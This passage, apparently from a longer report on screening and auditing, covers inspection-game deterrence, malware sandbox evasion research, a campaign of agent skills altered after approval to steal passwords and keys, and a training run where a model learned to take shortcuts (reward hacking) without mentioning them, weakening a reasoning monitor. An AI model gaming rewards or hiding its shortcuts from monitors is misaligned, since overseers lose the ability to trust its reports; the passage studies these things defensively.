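The method also needs a good estimate of the cost function, which measures how hard each change is to make. Hardt and his co-authors found efficient, nearly optimal methods for one natural class of cost functions. They also proved that, for cost functions in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies a firm that faces a second round in which the cost is uncertain and depends on the firm's earlier decision. That is closer to safety screening, where an attacker who has found a way past one check may be able to reuse it with little effort.

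People can respond to a check by improving the item as well as by evading the check. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) defines improvement as changing features that cause the outcome, and gaming as changing features that merely accompany it. If a scanner flags a software package for stealing passwords, removing the code that steals them improves the package, but making the theft harder to recognise leaves it as dangerous as before. Both changes remove the flag, which is why the two halves of the opening comparison look alike. The paper assumes that improvement usually takes more effort than gaming. If that holds for harmful items, a fall in flags after a check becomes widely known is some reason to suspect gaming.

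*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* reaches a related conclusion mathematically. The best classifier depends on how people respond to it, and nobody can observe those responses until it is in use. The classifier's designers therefore need labels collected after deployment, which for a platform include labels on cleared items.

### How much auditing deters an attacker

So far, the attacker has lost nothing by failing except the cost of the changes. *Inspection games*, which mathematicians developed in the 1960s to study arms-control treaties, add a punishment. Suppose that an author is considering a harmful item that is certain to pass the cheap check, so that only a random audit can stop it. Let *b* be the author's gain if the item stays up, *F* the penalty if the platform catches it, *a* the probability of an audit and *d* the sensitivity of the deep check. The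 platform catches the item with probability *ad*, so the author's expected payoff is:

payoff = (1 − *ad*) × *b* − *ad* × *F*

The payoff is negative, and a calculating author stays away, when *ad* × (*b* + *F*) is greater than *b*. That gives the deterrence condition:

*a* > *b* / (*d* × (*b* + *F*))

If the gain is 1, the penalty is 9 and the deep check's sensitivity is 0.8, the audit probability must exceed 1 / (0.8 × 10), or 12.5%. The next table varies the penalty and applies the result to the 9,425 items that the example platform normally clears.

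| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Audit probability needed | Audits of 9,425 cleared items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125% | impossible |
| 1 | 62.5% | about 5,900 |
| 9 | 12.5% | about 1,180 |
| 99 | 1.25% | about 120 |

In the top row, the author uses an anonymous account and loses nothing if the platform bans it, because opening another is free. More audits would remove more harm, but even if the platform audited every item, one in five would still get past the deep check, so authors would still gain by trying. Before audits could deter them, the platform would have to give them something to lose, such as a deposit, a verified identity or a reputation that takes months to build. Each of these also burdens honest newcomers.

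Deterring authors takes far more audits than measuring does. The 100 random audits per batch that are enough for measurement cover only 1.1% of cleared items. They would deter only authors who stood to lose about 117 times what they could gain.

Some attackers are easier to deter than this suggests, because they submit many similar items. One actor published 85 malicious agent skills from one template. If each item has a 1.1% chance of audit and the deep check catches 80% of the malicious items it audits, the chance of catching at least one of the 85 is about 52%. If the platform can then recognise the other copies and remove them, the actor loses the whole campaign.

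Slow audits weaken deterrence. The formula holds only if the author gains nothing from a caught item, but an item that steals passwords may already have stolen them by the time a reviewer opens it. If the author always keeps the full gain, the condition becomes *a* > *b* / (*dF*), and the threshold in the example rises from 12.5% to 13.9%. With a penalty equal to the gain, it rises from 62.5% to 125%, so even auditing every item would not deter the author.

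Audits must also be unpredictable. Authors are deterred by the audit probability of the item they would choose to submit, which may be quite different from the platform's average. If the platform audits 25% of items on weekdays and none at weekends, its average is well above 12.5%, but anyone who notices the pattern can avoid an audit by submitting on Saturday. To deter people, the platform should probably announce its audit rate, but it has to keep secret which items it will audit.

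Audits that deter attackers look useless because they find nothing. Managers then cut the audit budget, and submitting harmful items becomes worthwhile again. In game theory, such games usually reach equilibrium only when both sides act at random. The platform audits just often enough to make attackers indifferent between submitting harmful items and not, and attackers submit just enough harmful items to make audits worth their cost. A platform can do better by committing to a higher audit rate than this, but it has to keep paying for audits that find nothing.

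### Differing behaviour as evidence

Malware analysts usually examine a suspicious program by running it in a sandbox. Some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there, so it looks innocent. Analysts therefore treat different behaviour on an ordinary computer as a reason for suspicion, even if neither check detects any harm.

*Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues, 2010) shows that simply comparing a program's behavior in two environments produces many false alarms. The team ran ten malicious programs with no known sandbox checks in both environments, and five behaved differently. They then recorded everything the operating system returned to each program in the first environment, such as the time or the contents of a file, and supplied the same data in the second. With identical inputs, none of the ten behaved differently.

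The method also flagged all ten programs in a set chosen because their packaging software was known to detect one environment's emulator or malfunction in it. Some of the differences it flagged could therefore have been crashes rather than evasion. Ten programs are too few to establish a low error rate, since zero false alarms in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Both environments in these tests were virtual, so a program that detected both could have behaved harmlessly in each.

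Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti (2011), in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, dealt with random variation in another way. Their tool, Disarm, ran each program three times in each of four sandboxes. It compared the lasting changes that the program made to the system, together with its network activity, and gave each pair of runs a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The score was then roughly:

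evasion score = largest distance between two sandboxes − largest distance within one sandbox

The subtraction matters because about a quarter of the programs made different lasting changes even when the team reran them in the same sandbox. On 185 programs the team had examined by hand, a threshold of 0.4 caught all 43 whose behaviour depended on the sandbox and wrongly flagged one of the other 142. The team chose the threshold using these same programs, so the error rates would probably be higher on new ones.

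Those rates measure how well Disarm finds differences. It is less good at finding evasion, because the 43 differences had several causes:

| Cause of the difference | Programs |
|---|---|
| evasion of one of the two monitoring systems | 23 |
| the program needed Microsoft's .NET software, which only one sandbox had | 10 |
| other differences in installed software or settings | 6 |
| the program didn't work on German-language Windows | 4 |

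Disarm flagged 44 of 185 programs, all of which people had submitted for malware analysis. Of those 44, 23 were evading analysis, a precision of 52%. The other 21 were false alarms, which made up 13% of the 162 programs that weren't evading analysis. If a platform screened ordinary uploads this way and the behaviour of 13% of its 9,900 harmless items also depended on their surroundings, it would get nearly 1,300 false alarms. A difference in behaviour is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a program already under suspicion, but not to remove one that isn't.

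The sandboxes differed in controlled ways. Two of them used the same copy of Windows with different monitoring systems, so a difference between their results suggested that the monitoring was the cause. In a larger test on 1,686 programs, this pair's results differed for 15%, compared with only 3–8% for pairs with the same monitoring but different Windows installations. Differences that weren't caused by evasion were also useful, because they showed that some malware had failed to run in the team's main sandbox for lack of Java or other common software, which Lindorfer and colleagues could fix.

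All four of their sandboxes were emulated and shared a similar network connection. In *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) instead used real hardware as the reference. They ran programs on ordinary machines with no monitoring software inside and inferred the programs' behavior from changes to the disk and from network traffic. They compared the results with those from three common analysis systems and judged 5,835 of 110,005 samples (5.3%) to be evasive.

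That 5.3% represents 5,835 flagged samples, some of which may have behaved differently across the four systems for innocent reasons. Kirat and colleagues list three: random choices within the program, different software on the machines, and outside servers that respond differently from one run to the next. They synchronised the runs, which gives the servers less time to change. The 5.3% also leaves out any evasive samples dropped by the cheaper system that first selected samples likely to be sensitive to their environment.

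Even a test on a real machine can miss some of what a program does. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023), a talk based on data from 5.6 million computers, describes malware whose behavior varies across real hosts and over time. A sample that is inactive both in the sandbox and on the reference machine may still be active elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to *cloaking*, in which a website shows a harmless page to an inspector and a different one to ordinary visitors. An investigator can request the page in both roles and compare the results. But the results can also differ without cloaking, because news sites change by the minute, shops adjust prices and language to the visitor's country, and advertisements may change at every visit. The investigator therefore needs a baseline like Disarm's, obtained by requesting the page several times in the same role to measure this ordinary variation.

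### Items altered after approval

Two checks can also disagree because the item changed between them. In *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (TechRadar, 2026), the security company Zenity Labs describes a campaign on the registry skills.sh. Attackers published harmless copies of existing agent skills, then added instructions to steal passwords and access keys once the copies had gathered installs. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, counting repeat installs by the same user. Vercel, which owns the registry, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs had identified, but people who had installed them still had to delete their own copies.

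A careful expert could have examined one of these skills on the first day and correctly found it harmless, but that approval would not have covered later versions. A registry can address this by tying each approval to an exact version and repeating the checks whenever the files change. Its random audits should sample the versions that people are installing now, and it makes sense to select popular items more often when attackers wait for installs before they act.

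If a later check finds harm in an approved item, the registry can look for the cause by running today's deep check on an archived copy of the original. If the original passes and the current version fails, the item has changed. If both fail, the first check probably missed something. Without the archive, the registry may wrongly blame its scanner or the author.

### Adaptation without an attacker

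Items can become better at passing a check even if nobody studies the check or tries to get past it. Suppose 80 of the example platform's 100 harmful items are of a kind that the cheap check always catches, and 20 are of a kind that it always misses. If newcomers imitate whatever is still online, the next batch will consist mostly of the second kind, and the check's sensitivity will fall towards zero.

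Training can have a similar effect on an AI model. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Sometimes a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One cheap check is to search the model's written reasoning for mentions of shortcuts. A deeper check examines the solutions themselves.

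Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut that the reasoning mentioned could now cost the model points, while one that it didn't mention could escape the penalty, so training favoured silence. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

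| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts therefore fell by 61% while shortcuts probably became more common. The 61% measures words, and the number of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning seems to have fallen much less. At the start, about 89 of every 100 shortcuts were mentioned. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them in the solutions did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and about 80 of the 126 were mentioned. The number mentioned would then have fallen by only 10%, from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because signs in a solution are an indirect measure of shortcuts.

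The sensitivity of a monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89% to 64%. Its alerts would have fallen by a tenth while shortcuts rose by a quarter. This is a milder version of the comparison at the start of the section, with the solutions in place of the random audit.

Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, but the run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large run. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

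The same precaution works for other checks. A developer or platform can hold back at least one check, never training against it or sharing its results with the people who write the items. If items steadily improve on the check that everyone is adjusting to but not on the one held back, the improvement is probably in how the items look.
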